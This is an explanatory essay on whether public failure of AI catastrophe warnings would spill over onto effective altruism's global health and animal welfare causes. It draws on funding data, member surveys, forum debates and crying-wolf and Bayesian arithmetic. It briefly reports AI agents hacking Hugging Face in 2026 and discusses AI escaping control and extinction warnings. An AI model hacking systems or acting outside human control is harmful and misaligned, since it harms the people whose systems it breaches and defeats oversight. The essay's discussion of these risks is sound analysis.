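# Would failed AI risk warnings damage effective altruism's other causes?

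## The movement, its causes and its warnings about AI

Effective altruism is a philosophical and charitable movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and working time. They use evidence and argument to compare ways of helping, give equal weight to the well-being of people near and far, and choose problem areas, which they call causes, by asking where an extra dollar or career would achieve the most. Most of the movement's money goes to global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. These catastrophes include engineered pandemics and nuclear war, but members now rank the risks from artificial intelligence (AI) highest among them.

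All of this goes on under one name, so some members and some critics fear that malaria charities and farm-animal campaigns will also suffer if the public comes to believe that the AI warnings have failed. Assessing this fear requires knowing how the causes came together, how large each of them is, and what exactly the movement's members have warned of.

### From global poverty to AI

The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011, but the movement's central moral idea is older. In 1972 the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued that it makes no moral difference whether a person we can help is a neighbour's child or a stranger thousands of miles away. In the late 2000s several small groups began to act on similar ideas. GiveWell, an American organisation, looked for the charities that do the most good per dollar. In Oxford in 2009, Toby Ord, Bernadette Young and William MacAskill founded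 Giving What We Can, a society that began with 23 people and encourages its members to give away at least a tenth of their income. 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, advises people on how to do good through their careers. In 2011 the two Oxford groups set up an umbrella organisation and voted to name it the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The first cause was global poverty. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* recounts the argument that the world's poorest people are about 20 times worse off than someone on the American poverty line, and that GiveWell has found charities that can save a child's life for about $3,000, while health services in rich countries will spend over $1 million to save one. The founders accepted that argument, then asked whether some other problem might be even larger and more neglected. That led them to factory farming, on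 which philanthropists spend only about $400 million a year, and then to future generations, who can neither vote nor buy anything. Concern for future generations led them to existential risks, events that would end civilisation or permanently ruin its prospects. By 2016 80,000 Hours was writing that AI would probably be the most transformative technology of our lifetimes and would bring new existential risks.

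People worried about AI were part of the movement from early on, although that one organisation's retrospective account makes AI look like a late arrival. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), dates from 2000. In the late 2000s, people from its circle, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the discussion forum LessWrong were already mixing with the charity evaluators. Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, grew out of GiveWell and was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It has funded AI safety work since 2015, seven years before the launch of ChatGPT, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). AI's share of the movement's work has changed since then.

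### The change of focus

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but for years it kept publishing about many others. In the spring of 2025 it narrowed its active effort to helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, as it explained in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). Definitions of AGI vary, but it is roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. 80,000 Hours would keep its older articles online but promote them less, and readers should expect no new articles on unrelated topics for the foreseeable future. Its job board would still list other jobs, but with a higher bar for including them.

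The organisation also said that it would do less to build the wider effective altruism community, and little or no research into careers outside AI. It accepted that those areas would become more neglected, and pointed readers to Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good, which advise on some of them. It said that its values had not changed, and described the move as "taking a bet" that might not pay off. 80,000 Hours reported in a later review that in April of the same year it also left its parent charity and became legally separate, with its own boards.

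MacAskill put a similar choice to the whole movement in a 2025 memo, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. He wrote that the movement could dwindle into a legacy, retreat to its original causes, or take on the transition to a world with AGI as a central task, and he argued for the last. He did not ask anyone to drop global health or farm animals, and the AI problems he had in mind went well beyond AI escaping human control to include the character of AI systems and their possible welfare. In a 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he again discussed where people sympathetic to effective altruism should now direct their efforts.

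So a student who meets the movement through its career advice, or through its best-known living advocate after Singer, will hear mostly about AI.

### Where the money and the members are

Funding has shifted less. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimated for Giving What We Can that organisations in and around the movement directed about $2 billion to effective charities and projects in 2025, up from about $1.2 billion the year before. Half of the 2025 money went to global health. Coefficient Giving accounted for about half of the total, and its split between causes differs sharply from that of the other organisations.

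| Cause | All organisations | Coefficient Giving | All except Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | about 50% | about 35% | about 70% |
| Global catastrophic risks | about 30% | about 50% | about 10% |
| Animal welfare | about 10% | about 10% | about 5% |
| Climate change | about 5% | not listed | about 10% |
| Other or unknown | about 5% | about 5% | about 5% |

These figures are rough because Moore sorted the grants with the help of an AI model and several funders, some of them active in AI, did not report. He also does not separate AI from pandemics and other catastrophes. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety research provide a lower limit. They rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, and the 2025 total is about 8% of the $2 billion, so AI's share is somewhere between 8% and 30%. The table also implies that one funder gave roughly $500 million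 of the roughly $600 million that went to catastrophic risks, and about $350 million to global health.

The balance may shift back towards health in 2026. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) puts its grants at $418 million in 2025 and expects them to approach or pass $1 billion this year. Much of the increase depends on a $1 billion commitment from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes its current increase in giving as a one-off surge from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

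Much larger sums could later come from the AI industry itself. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) cites an estimate that the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Some of the people who stand to become rich were effective givers long before. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for example, took the Giving What We Can pledge as a student. Moore cautions that nobody knows when this money will appear or how much of it will follow effective altruist principles.

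Members' opinions are more evenly divided among causes than the career advice or the budget. Pedersen and Moss, in *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization*, analysed about 1,850 responses from the community. Respondents rated each cause on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources to being the top priority, and could give more than one cause the highest rating. AI risks were a top priority for 35%, global health and poverty for 30%, animal welfare for 21% and biosecurity for 15%. Global health led clearly when the survey began in 2015, but AI has risen steadily since and is now tied with it.

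Highly engaged members of the movement favour longtermist causes, those chosen for their effect on the far future, more than less engaged members do. When asked to divide the movement's resources, respondents who called themselves highly engaged gave 38.9% to longtermist causes, which in this survey included catastrophic risks, and 29.6% to causes that help people alive today. Less engaged respondents gave 29.7% and 45.8% respectively. The *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* found a similar preference among people who help to run the movement's shared institutions, who would put 26.8% of resources into AI, 15.7% into global health and 14.7% into farm animals. The people most likely to speak for effective altruism are thus somewhat keener on AI than those who only follow it, though even they would give most of the resources to other causes.

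### What kind of warning

Here, an AI warning means a public statement that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. These warnings differ in what would count as evidence against them.

Anyone can check a dated forecast once its date has passed. When 80,000 Hours first announced its change of focus, in March 2025, it said it was "plausible that frontier AI companies will develop AGI by 2030". This forecast is weak because "plausible" is weaker than "will", people disagree about what AGI is, and it predicts a capability, not the catastrophe that might follow from it. But it includes a year, so in January 2031 people will be able to compare it with what happened. Early in 2026, 80,000 Hours pushed the date back, changing the wording to "within the next decade". It explained in a note that it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither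 period more than a 50% chance.

A probabilistic warning gives a disaster some chance of happening, often a low one. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith how his organisation had justified its interest in AI a decade ago, when most people found the subject strange: "It's a low probability, but a really big outcome". Berger did not put a number on the probability or name a year. The absence of a disaster is compatible with any probability short of certainty, so there is no obvious point at which to judge whether a warning like this one was wrong.

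Other warnings are about an unsolved problem and aren't tied to a date. MIRI concluded in 2023 and 2024 that human extinction was the default result of further AI development, and in 2025 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The book's conditional warning depends on the claim that nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe. A superintelligence that left people alive would refute the warning, and a working solution to the safety problem would make it obsolete, but the passing of time alone doesn't refute it. The warning is much more confident than Berger's because it treats disaster as the expected result if anyone builds superintelligence.

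In practice, the strands appear together. 80,000 Hours opened its announcement by giving a year (2030), calling the risk "significant" without putting a number on it, and complaining that people had done only limited work to reduce it.

### How the catastrophe might not come

Years could pass without a catastrophe for four reasons, and each would have different implications for the warnings.

AI progress could stall short of AGI because the methods stop improving, or because money or computing power runs out. Berger admits he half expected a slowdown in each of the past few years, and none came, but a run of fast years does not rule one out. A long stall would make the forecasts that gave dates clearly wrong. It would not refute Yudkowsky and Soares's conditional warning, because nobody would have built the AI they warn about, and the risk would return if progress resumed.

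AGI could arrive and prove easier to direct than the pessimists supposed, with ordinary engineering and law enough to contain it. In that case, anyone who had correctly forecast its arrival date may well have been wrong about the danger.

Effort could avert the disaster. The organisation 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend and containing those that do not. If their methods work, or if governments hold dangerous systems back in time, the warning will have succeeded. But from outside, this would look almost exactly as if AGI had been manageable all along, because in both cases the systems exist and civilisation carries on. Telling the cases apart requires a view of what would have happened without the work.

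AI could also cause harm that falls far short of what people had been warned about. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a hub for software developers. Smith reports that OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a safety organisation that Coefficient Giving helped to start, to help analyse the breach. An attack like this does real harm and gives some support to people who had worried about AI systems acting outside human control, but it is nowhere near the end of civilisation. A long series of such incidents, including much worse ones, could convince some people that the warnings were right and others that they were wildly exaggerated.

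A warning is *seen* to fail when an audience judges it to have been wrong, whether or not it was. A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not happen, and the crying-wolf effect is a fall in people's trust in, or response to, later warnings because earlier ones were false alarms. Reputational spillover is a change in the standing of one cause or organisation caused by what happened to another. Either effect can occur without the other. People might stop listening to AI researchers but give to malaria charities exactly as before, which would be crying wolf without spillover. Donors might also think less of a malaria charity because of its association with the AI warnings, which would be spillover even though the charity had never warned of anything. Work on pandemics is exposed to both effects because it shares the movement's name and consists largely of warnings.

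## The view that other causes would pay for failed AI warnings

On this view, if people come to think that the AI warnings were mistaken, charities that never warned of anything will lose support as well. In its strongest form it is a chain of four claims:

1. A large or influential audience comes to believe that the AI warnings failed.
2. That audience loses trust in the people and organisations that gave them.
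3. The distrust spreads to global health, animal welfare and the other causes that share effective altruism's name.
4. Those causes then lose donations, recruits or access to policymakers.

In this form, the view assumes fairly little. People can lose faith in 2031 over a warning that comes true in 2036. It would be enough for a few dozen large donors, or the students the movement hopes to recruit, to lose faith, even if the general public did not. Even a small loss would matter. At GiveWell's estimate of about $3,000 per life saved, a $3 million drop in donations to the best malaria charities would mean roughly 1,000 deaths.

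But the chain needs all four claims, so doubt about any one of them weakens the whole chain. To use made-up numbers, someone who gives each claim a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 66%. If they lower one claim to 30%, the chance for the whole chain falls to about 22%.

### A bet that members made knowingly

In April 2025 some people with ties to effective altruism were describing themselves as only "adjacent" to it. Nanda (2025), in *Neel Nanda's Quick takes*, a page of short posts on the movement's main forum, wrote that he still identified as an effective altruist. He condemned the fraud at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose collapse in 2022 damaged the movement's reputation because the exchange's founder had been a major donor. But he said the fraud did not affect whether he endorsed the philosophy.

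Yarrow Bouchard, commenting as Yarrow, replied that her own estrangement had nothing to do with FTX. She had become interested in the movement before it had a name and later helped to run a university group. She thought that effective altruism had become a movement about the imminent arrival of AGI, that AGI was not imminent, and that the movement's credibility would therefore "diminish significantly over the next 5 years". She also thought that members would bear more responsibility for this than they had for FTX, because only insiders had at first known of many of the warning signs at FTX, while the evidence against near-term AGI was public and members had adopted the belief "consciously, knowingly, deliberately".

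That December, Bouchard (2025) returned to the comparison in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, which she called a time capsule for community members to open when the boom in AI investment collapses. She wrote that more than 99% of members had no direct personal connection to FTX, but that most had played at least a small part in forming the community's opinion on AGI, even if only by trusting that the community was probably right.

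The December post is more cautious about reputation than the April comment. Bouchard did not expect a crash to cut off the movement's funding or involve it in a moral scandal. She said a crash might indirectly damage the movement's reputation, but that it was too early to tell. She mainly wanted members to examine their own reasoning, as many had done after FTX. She does not say in either text that malaria charities or farm-animal campaigns would lose donors. Although she is the most direct proponent of the view, she argues mostly for its first half.

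Some readers rejected the comparison with FTX. Henry Stanley pointed out that many organisations had depended on FTX's money and were left struggling when it vanished, whereas he knew of none that relied on the fortunes a crash might wipe out. He also doubted that being wrong about timelines was the same kind of catastrophe. David T, who does not expect AGI in 2027 "or ever", foresaw only "a bit of a blow" for those who had attached great weight to that date, since many members had avoided doing so or had hedged with probabilities. Mjreard thought Bouchard's evidence fell well short of justifying her confidence, but agreed that members were overestimating how close AGI is and would "incur some credibility costs".

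The claim that members chose this bet is also too broad. Most respondents to the movement's 2024 survey did not rate AI a top priority, and somebody who gives to malaria charities and ignores AI has not bet on AGI. The claim fits 80,000 Hours and the other organisations that speak for the movement much better.

### The forecast and the argument

Bouchard's forecast is extreme. In April 2025 she put the chance of AGI by the start of 2030 at significantly less than 0.1%. By February 2026 she put the chance of AGI within the next decade at much less than 0.01%, and in October 2026 she was still publishing arguments against fears of superhuman AI. Aïda Lahlou, one of her more sympathetic readers, wrote in February 2026 that she no longer thought AGI was a distant prospect, partly because AI had jumped from 5% to 87.5% on a test of abstract reasoning that had seemed to show that AGI was far off.

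Someone can reject the forecast and still accept most of the argument, which is that people will trust the movement less if AGI has not arrived by 2030. Even a person who thinks AGI by 2030 is quite likely should worry about the cases in which it doesn't arrive, and 80,000 Hours, in its own revised estimate, puts the chance of AGI by then below 50%.

The part about blame is harder to separate from the dispute over the evidence. Members made a foreseeable mistake only if the public evidence was already clearly against them, and Bouchard and her critics disagree about whether it was. She cited a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI experts thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Mjreard replied that "unlikely" is compatible with a chance of 10% or more, which would be enough to justify the movement's efforts. A commenter called Jason accepted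 that the experts might have meant this but noted that the survey doesn't show that they did. David Mathers added that people attach very different percentages to such words.

So the survey cannot show that betting on AI was obviously foolish. It is stronger evidence against anyone who told the public that AGI by 2030 was close to certain. If 2030 passes without AGI, a member who gave it a 15% chance will have little to apologise for, and it would be unfair to judge them as harshly as someone who claimed near certainty. The view that other causes would suffer is partly a prediction that audiences will make that unfair judgement.

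### One claim behind every cause

A wrong AI forecast has no bearing on whether bed nets prevent malaria, so if it harms the charities that hand them out, it will probably do so by weakening people's reasons for trusting the recommendation to donate to those charities.

Effective altruism asks people to do unusual things, such as give a tenth of their income to strangers, care about the welfare of hens, or change careers because of a technology that does not exist yet. Hardly anyone can check all of the research behind these requests, so people take much of it on trust. In every case, they trust it because they believe the movement's researchers weigh evidence carefully and follow it even to odd conclusions. A large, public forecasting error would be evidence against that belief. Anyone who had accepted several of the movement's recommendations because of that belief would have some reason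 to doubt all of them, including those unrelated to AI.

This mechanism has clearly worked in reverse at least once. The journalist Dylan Matthews attended an effective altruism conference in 2015, was taken aback by how much of the talk was about AI, and published an article warning that speculation was distracting a movement capable of great good for the poor. Matthews, who now works for Coefficient Giving, retracted that article in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026). He said that because people in the movement had foreseen the importance of AI, he now trusted them "much, much more", including on predictions that still sound wild to him. If a success can raise trust in a community's judgement, a failure can presumably lower it. But Matthews mostly describes trusting these people more about AI and its effects. He does not report thinking better of their malaria charities, which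 he already admired.

How far the doubt would spread depends on whether people think the same kind of reasoning produced both recommendations. Estimates of lives saved by bed nets rest on trials and death counts, while forecasts of AGI rest on trends in computing and test scores, and on a good deal of personal judgement. Bouchard herself thinks the difference is enormous. She asks what happened to "that GiveWell rigour" and complains that the AI work abandoned the charity evaluators' standards. Someone who agrees with her on this could conclude in 2031 that the AI forecasters had been careless and still trust GiveWell completely.

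In his replies to her post, Jason drew a related distinction between two possible criticisms. One is that the movement spends too much on AI given how remote the danger is, and the other is that its reasoning about AI has declined since ChatGPT appeared. These criticisms call for different remedies and carry different risks for the other causes. The movement can correct overspending by moving the money, but a reputation for poor reasoning would be harder to confine to AI, particularly if people suspected that the poor reasoning came from something the whole community shares.

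Some members suspect that. In her first comment, in December 2025, Lahlou argued that so many members have personal and financial stakes in AI that a lack of outside review creates the appearance of bias, and often actual bias. She thought this was already harming the movement as a whole. Her later change of mind was about AGI and did not address this complaint. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, hbesceli (2026) sees serious reasons to worry that the movement has become "more ideological and less truth-seeking". Both are insiders, who care far more about the community's habits of thought than the average donor does. A person who gives $50 a month for bed nets may never have heard that the movement claims to reason unusually well, and so would have no such belief to lose. The mechanism should therefore be strongest among committed members, potential recruits and donors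 who follow the movement's advice across several causes.

### The fear within AI safety

People who work on AI safety have a more immediate version of the same worry. In December 2025 *MIT Technology Review* published a set of interviews by the journalist Garrison Lovely, who had spoken to 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. GPT-5 had disappointed many users that summer, and White House officials were saying that events had already proved the "doomers" wrong. Lovely explains in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a post on his newsletter Obsolete, that most of his interviewees expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before but had not changed their minds about the danger. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told him that the case for concern "isn't about imminence".

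Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, feared that the public would not make that distinction. She expected that if the short timelines turn out to be wrong, even people who are concerned about AI safety but never gave a short timeline would lose credibility. The AI researcher David Krueger complained that people attribute such views to him. His complaint is in one way more useful evidence than Toner's prediction, because he was describing how people treat him now. If listeners already attribute one researcher's forecast to another, they are unlikely to distinguish between the two when they assign blame.

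Jason made the same point about policy. AI safety increasingly depends on laws, and therefore on support from people outside the field. If those people associate AI safety with the belief that AGI is imminent, he wrote, a crash could damage the field's credibility seriously and perhaps irrevocably. He also saw why someone might take that risk, since policymakers seldom take strong action over something that may be decades away.

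Not everyone who expects a crash thinks it would discredit the people who warned about AI. Remmelt (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, predicted outrage at the companies over the wasted money and the harm done, and thought campaigners would have a chance to restrict the companies while they were weak. If that is right, a crash could help at least the companies' fiercest critics.

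Toner, Krueger and Jason were all talking about spillover within AI safety, so what they said is weak evidence about spillover to work on malaria or farm animals. People can easily mistake one AI researcher's views for another's, since the researchers work on the same subject, appear in the same articles and often want the same laws. A charity that distributes bed nets doesn't run that risk. Distrust of the forecasters would spread to it only if people knew that it belonged to the same movement and thought that this mattered.

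### Members who have already drifted away

Some members say that the focus on AI has been reducing support for the movement for years, without any failed forecast. One of them, Bouchard, joined because of global poverty and felt that the movement had "gone from tuberculosis to transhumanism". A year later, in *EA 1.0 vs. EA 2.0*, Bouchard (2026) wanted separate names for the older movement centred on poverty and the newer one centred on AI, and encouraged others to set up a new forum for the older one. Forum users downvoted the post to a negative score.

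Others have described a quieter estrangement. In 2026 Matt Reardon, who was starting a project to revive the movement's in-person groups, wrote about how unstoppable the movement had seemed in 2022. One member replied that people who do not work on AI safety now gain less professionally and socially from taking part than they did then. The member said it is hard to discuss your work with people who can rarely help with it and sometimes look down on it. The member's values had not changed, but being active in the community no longer seemed to serve them.

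In the comments on Matthews's retraction, someone named Henry admitted that he had been wrong to dismiss AI, but still thought the movement might have achieved more if it had stuck to malaria nets and cage-free hens and had not lost momentum "when AI Safety alienated people". Another commenter replied that nets are worth much less if AI kills everyone within a few years. Henry agreed, but said that improving people's lives would still matter a lot in the futures between extinction and utopia, which he considered more likely. A former researcher at Giving What We Can had once shared the worry about alienating people and had opposed 80,000 Hours narrowing its focus. He now thought he had been wrong about much of that, because he had seen how fast AI was developing.

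These accounts are anecdotes, and people who care enough to stay and argue are the most likely to write them. They make it plausible that the AI focus can leave other causes with fewer recruits. But the members who drifted away did so while AI was advancing quickly and its forecasters were gaining admirers like Matthews. They left because the movement's attention had shifted, which can happen whether the warnings turn out right or wrong. That shift will also make the effects of failed warnings harder to study. If fewer young people go into global health through effective altruism in 2031, part of the drop will be because 80,000 Hours stopped recruiting for it in 2025.

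Funding may have followed a similar course. In the thread under Bouchard's post, David Denkenberger said that groups working on other global catastrophes had had to shrink or turn almost entirely to AI, though he acknowledged that his ties to one of them biased him. But a commenter under Matthews's piece thought that the early interest in AI could end up paying for the other causes. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The commenter put that at about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever disbursed, and expected a good share to go to causes other than AI. The pledges could also yield much less, since an AI crash that embarrassed the forecasters might also wipe out the value of the co-founders' shares.

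## The view that an unmet warning is not a failed one

Some people who worry about AI accept that many years may pass without a catastrophe, but deny that this would show the warnings had failed. An unlikely disaster usually won't happen, even if the warning about it was well founded. On this view, people who stopped trusting the forecasters in 2031 merely because no catastrophe had happened yet would be making a mistake, and any resulting harm to malaria charities would come from that mistake.

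### The price of a false alarm

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argues for this view in *how much should the ideal person cry wolf*. She observes that the boy in the fable was lying, but people are now accused of crying wolf even when they sound an honest alarm about something that turns out fine. Several people have asked her whether AI safety researchers did this over one of the earlier GPT models. She knew of nobody who had and was tempted to say so, but she thinks this defence concedes too much because it accepts that even one false alarm would have been shameful.

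Her own argument is about costs. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than turning out for nothing, then up to 99 false alarms are a fair price for stopping one attack. The number follows from a standard rule for decisions under uncertainty, which is to warn when the probability of the disaster (*p*) times the loss it would cause (*L*) exceeds the cost of the warning (*C*):

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*

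When *L* is 100 times *C*, the threshold is 1%. A shepherd who calls out whenever the chance of a wolf is exactly 1% will, on average, give 99 false alarms for every real wolf. Answering those hundred calls takes as much effort as the flock is worth, so the village breaks even. If he calls out only when the chance is 5%, he gives an average of 19 false alarms per wolf, and the village puts in 20 units of effort to save a flock worth 100.

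The rule in this form assumes that a warning always prevents the loss. If the villagers save the flock only half the time, the threshold doubles to 2% and the tolerable number of false alarms falls to 49. The rule also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. One reader of Grace's essay pointed out that the shepherd's ratio might be 100 to 1 while his neighbours' is only 10 to 1, in which case they should get up only if the chance of a wolf is at least 10%. After twenty false alarms, the shepherd may still be right to call while his neighbours are right to stay in bed, so nobody will come even if the next alarm is real.

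Something similar may be true of AI. Members of the movement who count the loss of all future generations put *L* far higher than most of their listeners. They will want to warn at probabilities that many listeners think too small to bother with, even when both sides agree on the probability.

### A 5% chance of wolf

The best-known version of this argument within the movement is a short story by Kat Woods, which now appears under the name Spartz (2022), in *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*. The boy calls out that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers come running, find nothing and call him an alarmist. The next day he gives the same warning, fewer people come, and again there is no wolf. On the third day nobody comes, and a wolf eats them all. Woods compares this with the years before COVID-19, when people concluded from SARS and the H1N1 flu that those who worried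 about pandemics were alarmists. (H1N1 is an awkward example, since the World Health Organization did declare it a pandemic in 2009, though it proved much milder than many had feared.)

The villagers did misjudge the evidence. If the boy's estimates were right, there was a 90% chance of seeing no wolf on either of the first two days, so those days told them almost nothing. He would have had to give 14 such warnings before a wolf was more likely than not to have appeared. But the wolf's arrival on the third day also makes him look better than he usually would have, since the chance of a wolf within three days was only about 14%. Usually no wolf would have come after three warnings, and the villagers would still have had no idea whether he was good at estimating the chance of wolves.

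In the comments, the philosopher Michael Plant distinguished two things the boy might be doing. The boy might be describing a standing danger, a 5% chance that a wolf will come on any given evening, in which case villagers who panic immediately have misunderstood him. Or he might be shouting that there is a wolf whenever he thinks the chance is at least 5%. The villagers would then have good reason to ignore him, as people ignore oversensitive car alarms. Plant thought neither case closely resembled warnings of human extinction. He compared those to a village with many boys, whose estimates range from negligible to virtually certain, and none of whom claims the wolf has already arrived.

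### How much trust a quiet period should cost

Bayes's rule gives the amount of trust an audience should lose in someone whose warning isn't followed by disaster. Suppose the audience hears a warning of a 10% chance of disaster and thinks the warner is equally likely to be calibrated or alarmist. Disaster follows 10% of such warnings if the warner is calibrated, but only 1% if the warner is alarmist. The probability of no disaster is therefore 90% in the first case and 99% in the second. If no disaster occurs, the chance that the warner is calibrated falls from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%.

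| Warning | What happens next | Chance that the warner is calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in each period | one quiet period | 48% |
| 10% in each period | ten independent quiet periods | 28% |
| 50% in one period | one quiet period | 34% |
| 90% in one period | one quiet period | 9% |
| 10% over fifty years | ten quiet years | 49.5% |

In every row, the audience starts at even odds and the alarmist's true rate is 1% over the period of the warning. One failed 90% warning lowers trust as much as about 24 warnings at 10% that pass without a disaster. A confident forecast with a date therefore puts far more credibility at risk than a warning of an unlikely disaster.

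The last row matters most for AI. The second row assumes ten separate tests, but someone who says every year that there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within the next fifty years is mostly repeating the same warning about one event of unknown date. If the danger is spread evenly over those fifty years, ten quiet years should hardly change anyone's opinion of that person. Someone who says every January that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe that year has made ten separate predictions after a decade, and should expect to be judged on all of them.

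An audience can trust a warner less and still have reason to listen. Before any quiet periods, the audience in the second row should put the chance of danger in the next period at 5.5%, halfway between 10% and 1%. After ten quiet periods, it should lower that to about 3.5%. This is well above Grace's 1% threshold, so the shepherd should still want to hear the warnings.

His neighbours, who need a 10% chance of danger before they will get up, would have stayed in bed for the person who said 10%. They would have got up for the one who said 90%, because they would have put the chance at about 45%. After one false alarm, their estimate would fall to about 9% and they would stay in bed. This gives campaigners a bad incentive, because an overconfident warning can get a response that a modest one never would, though it may work only once.

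The blogger Scott Alexander does similar arithmetic in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. He imagines being unsure whether each new weapon America sends to Ukraine carries a 2% chance of provoking Russia to use a tactical nuclear weapon, or no chance. If he starts out thinking the two theories equally likely, three shipments without a nuclear attack should only lower the probability of the 2% theory from 50% to 48.5%. His main example is a doctor who warns a patient that an experimental drug may not be safe at 100 mg, then at 250 mg, then at 500 mg. The patient takes each dose without harm, decides the doctor is a fraud, and dies after taking 1,000 mg. Alexander thinks critics of AI safety make the same mistake when they mock people for wanting tests of each new generation of larger models.

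He admits that this defence could excuse too much. He invents a pundit, Penny Panic, who says before every election that a Republican victory will end democracy. The risk of poisoning increases with the dose, but there is no reason to think the risk Penny describes must increase with every election until it is certain. People should lose trust in her slowly if she gives a 2% chance each time, and quickly if she gives 98%.

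So the doctor's defence works only for dangers that are bound to arrive eventually. Alexander thinks AI is one, because he would be surprised if it still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists in 2500. Those dangers are serious but far less severe than human extinction. A sceptic could agree that AI will eventually help somebody commit a terrible crime and still think that extinction warnings are more like Penny's.

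### The search for failed predictions

If most AI warnings have been modest or are not yet due, confident ones that have already failed should be hard to find. Early in 2025, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum looked for some in five accusations that AI safety advocates had cried wolf. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, had made one of them, saying that AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". None of the five cited a specific prediction that had failed. Three famous documents from 2023 (the open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, the short public statement on extinction risk and Yudkowsky's article in *Time*) gave no dates. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2023 that AI would outsmart people within 5 to 20 years, so his prediction can't be shown wrong until 2043.

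The writer also asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that events had since refuted, and received none that met this standard. This is only weak evidence that no such predictions exist, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of the writer's followers were on the same side of the debate, and the writer admitted that the standard was high.

Some warnings came close to counting as failed predictions. A 2023 report by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, classified models trained with as few as 10²³ computing operations among those that could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. It proposed that their developers submit to outside audits and halt or withdraw any model they could not show to be trustworthy. Meta had already released a model above that threshold. The writer thought the threshold was a mistake but not a failed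 prediction, because proposing a rule is different from predicting a disaster without it.

That distinction is sound, since a town that sets a speed limit of 30 miles an hour isn't predicting that every car travelling at 31 will crash. But anyone who proposes a rule is still making a judgment about probability. By the same reasoning that produced the 99 false alarms, people who want costly audits above a threshold must think the danger there is large enough to justify the cost. If hundreds of models pass the threshold harmlessly, supporters of the audits should lower their estimate of the danger, and others may fairly ask whether they have.

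The clearest example of crying wolf was an allegation that the protest group StopAI once claimed that every model above 10²³ operations risked causing extinction, then later removed the claim from its website. The writer found this plausible but could not confirm it, and asked critics not to judge a whole movement by its fringe.

The writer rejected the accusation but accepted a deadline: if nobody has built an AI capable of disempowering humanity within ten years at most, it will be fair to say that the safety community cried wolf. Grace's argument contains no such date. The writer thought superintelligence within ten years more likely than not. The deadline falls in about 2035, which is also the end of the period in which 80,000 Hours now thinks AGI is most likely to arrive.

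### Whether the case needs a date

Stuart Russell's comment that the case for concern isn't about imminence suggests another answer. His point is logically sound, because if nobody knows how to control a machine much more capable than people, that is a problem whether the machine arrives in 2028 or 2058. Toner said something similar in the same set of interviews. According to Obsolete, she said that many people should be working on the problem if AGI is possible even within the next 30 years.

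But dates still affect what people should do about the danger. 80,000 Hours stopped publishing on unrelated problems because AGI might arrive by 2030, not merely because AI might be dangerous at some point this century. If AGI is still far off in 2035, Russell's argument will still hold, but the reasons for reorganising a career-advice charity around it so quickly will look much weaker.

Critics sometimes call a forecast wrong before its date has passed. After GPT-5's launch, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior adviser on AI, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong". Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI could develop over the following few years, called such remarks "deranged and/or dishonest". One disappointing model could reasonably have led people to expect AGI somewhat later, but it could not refute a forecast for 2027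 or 2030.

The forum essay recommended that the safety community make fewer and less specific forecasts, so that critics would have less to attack. *AI 2027* instead has a year in its title and enough detail for people to check it against events as they happen. If readers take the scenario as a confident forecast, Kokotajlo risks the loss of trust described in the fourth row of the table. But he can also earn trust that a vaguer forecaster could not, because he can point to any early predictions that proved right before the most important ones fall due.

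### Warnings that nothing can count against

Avoiding dates makes AI warnings harder to test, and critics have noticed. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu 2025) attacks Yudkowsky and Soares's book on these grounds. The three critics have an interest in the matter, since they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose opponents say its work will destroy the world. They argue that a theory about how training shapes an AI's motives should make testable predictions about existing systems, and that this one doesn't. They don't demand a murderous superintelligence as evidence. When a colleague brings homemade cookies to the office, they write, it is logically possible that the cookies are poisoned, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

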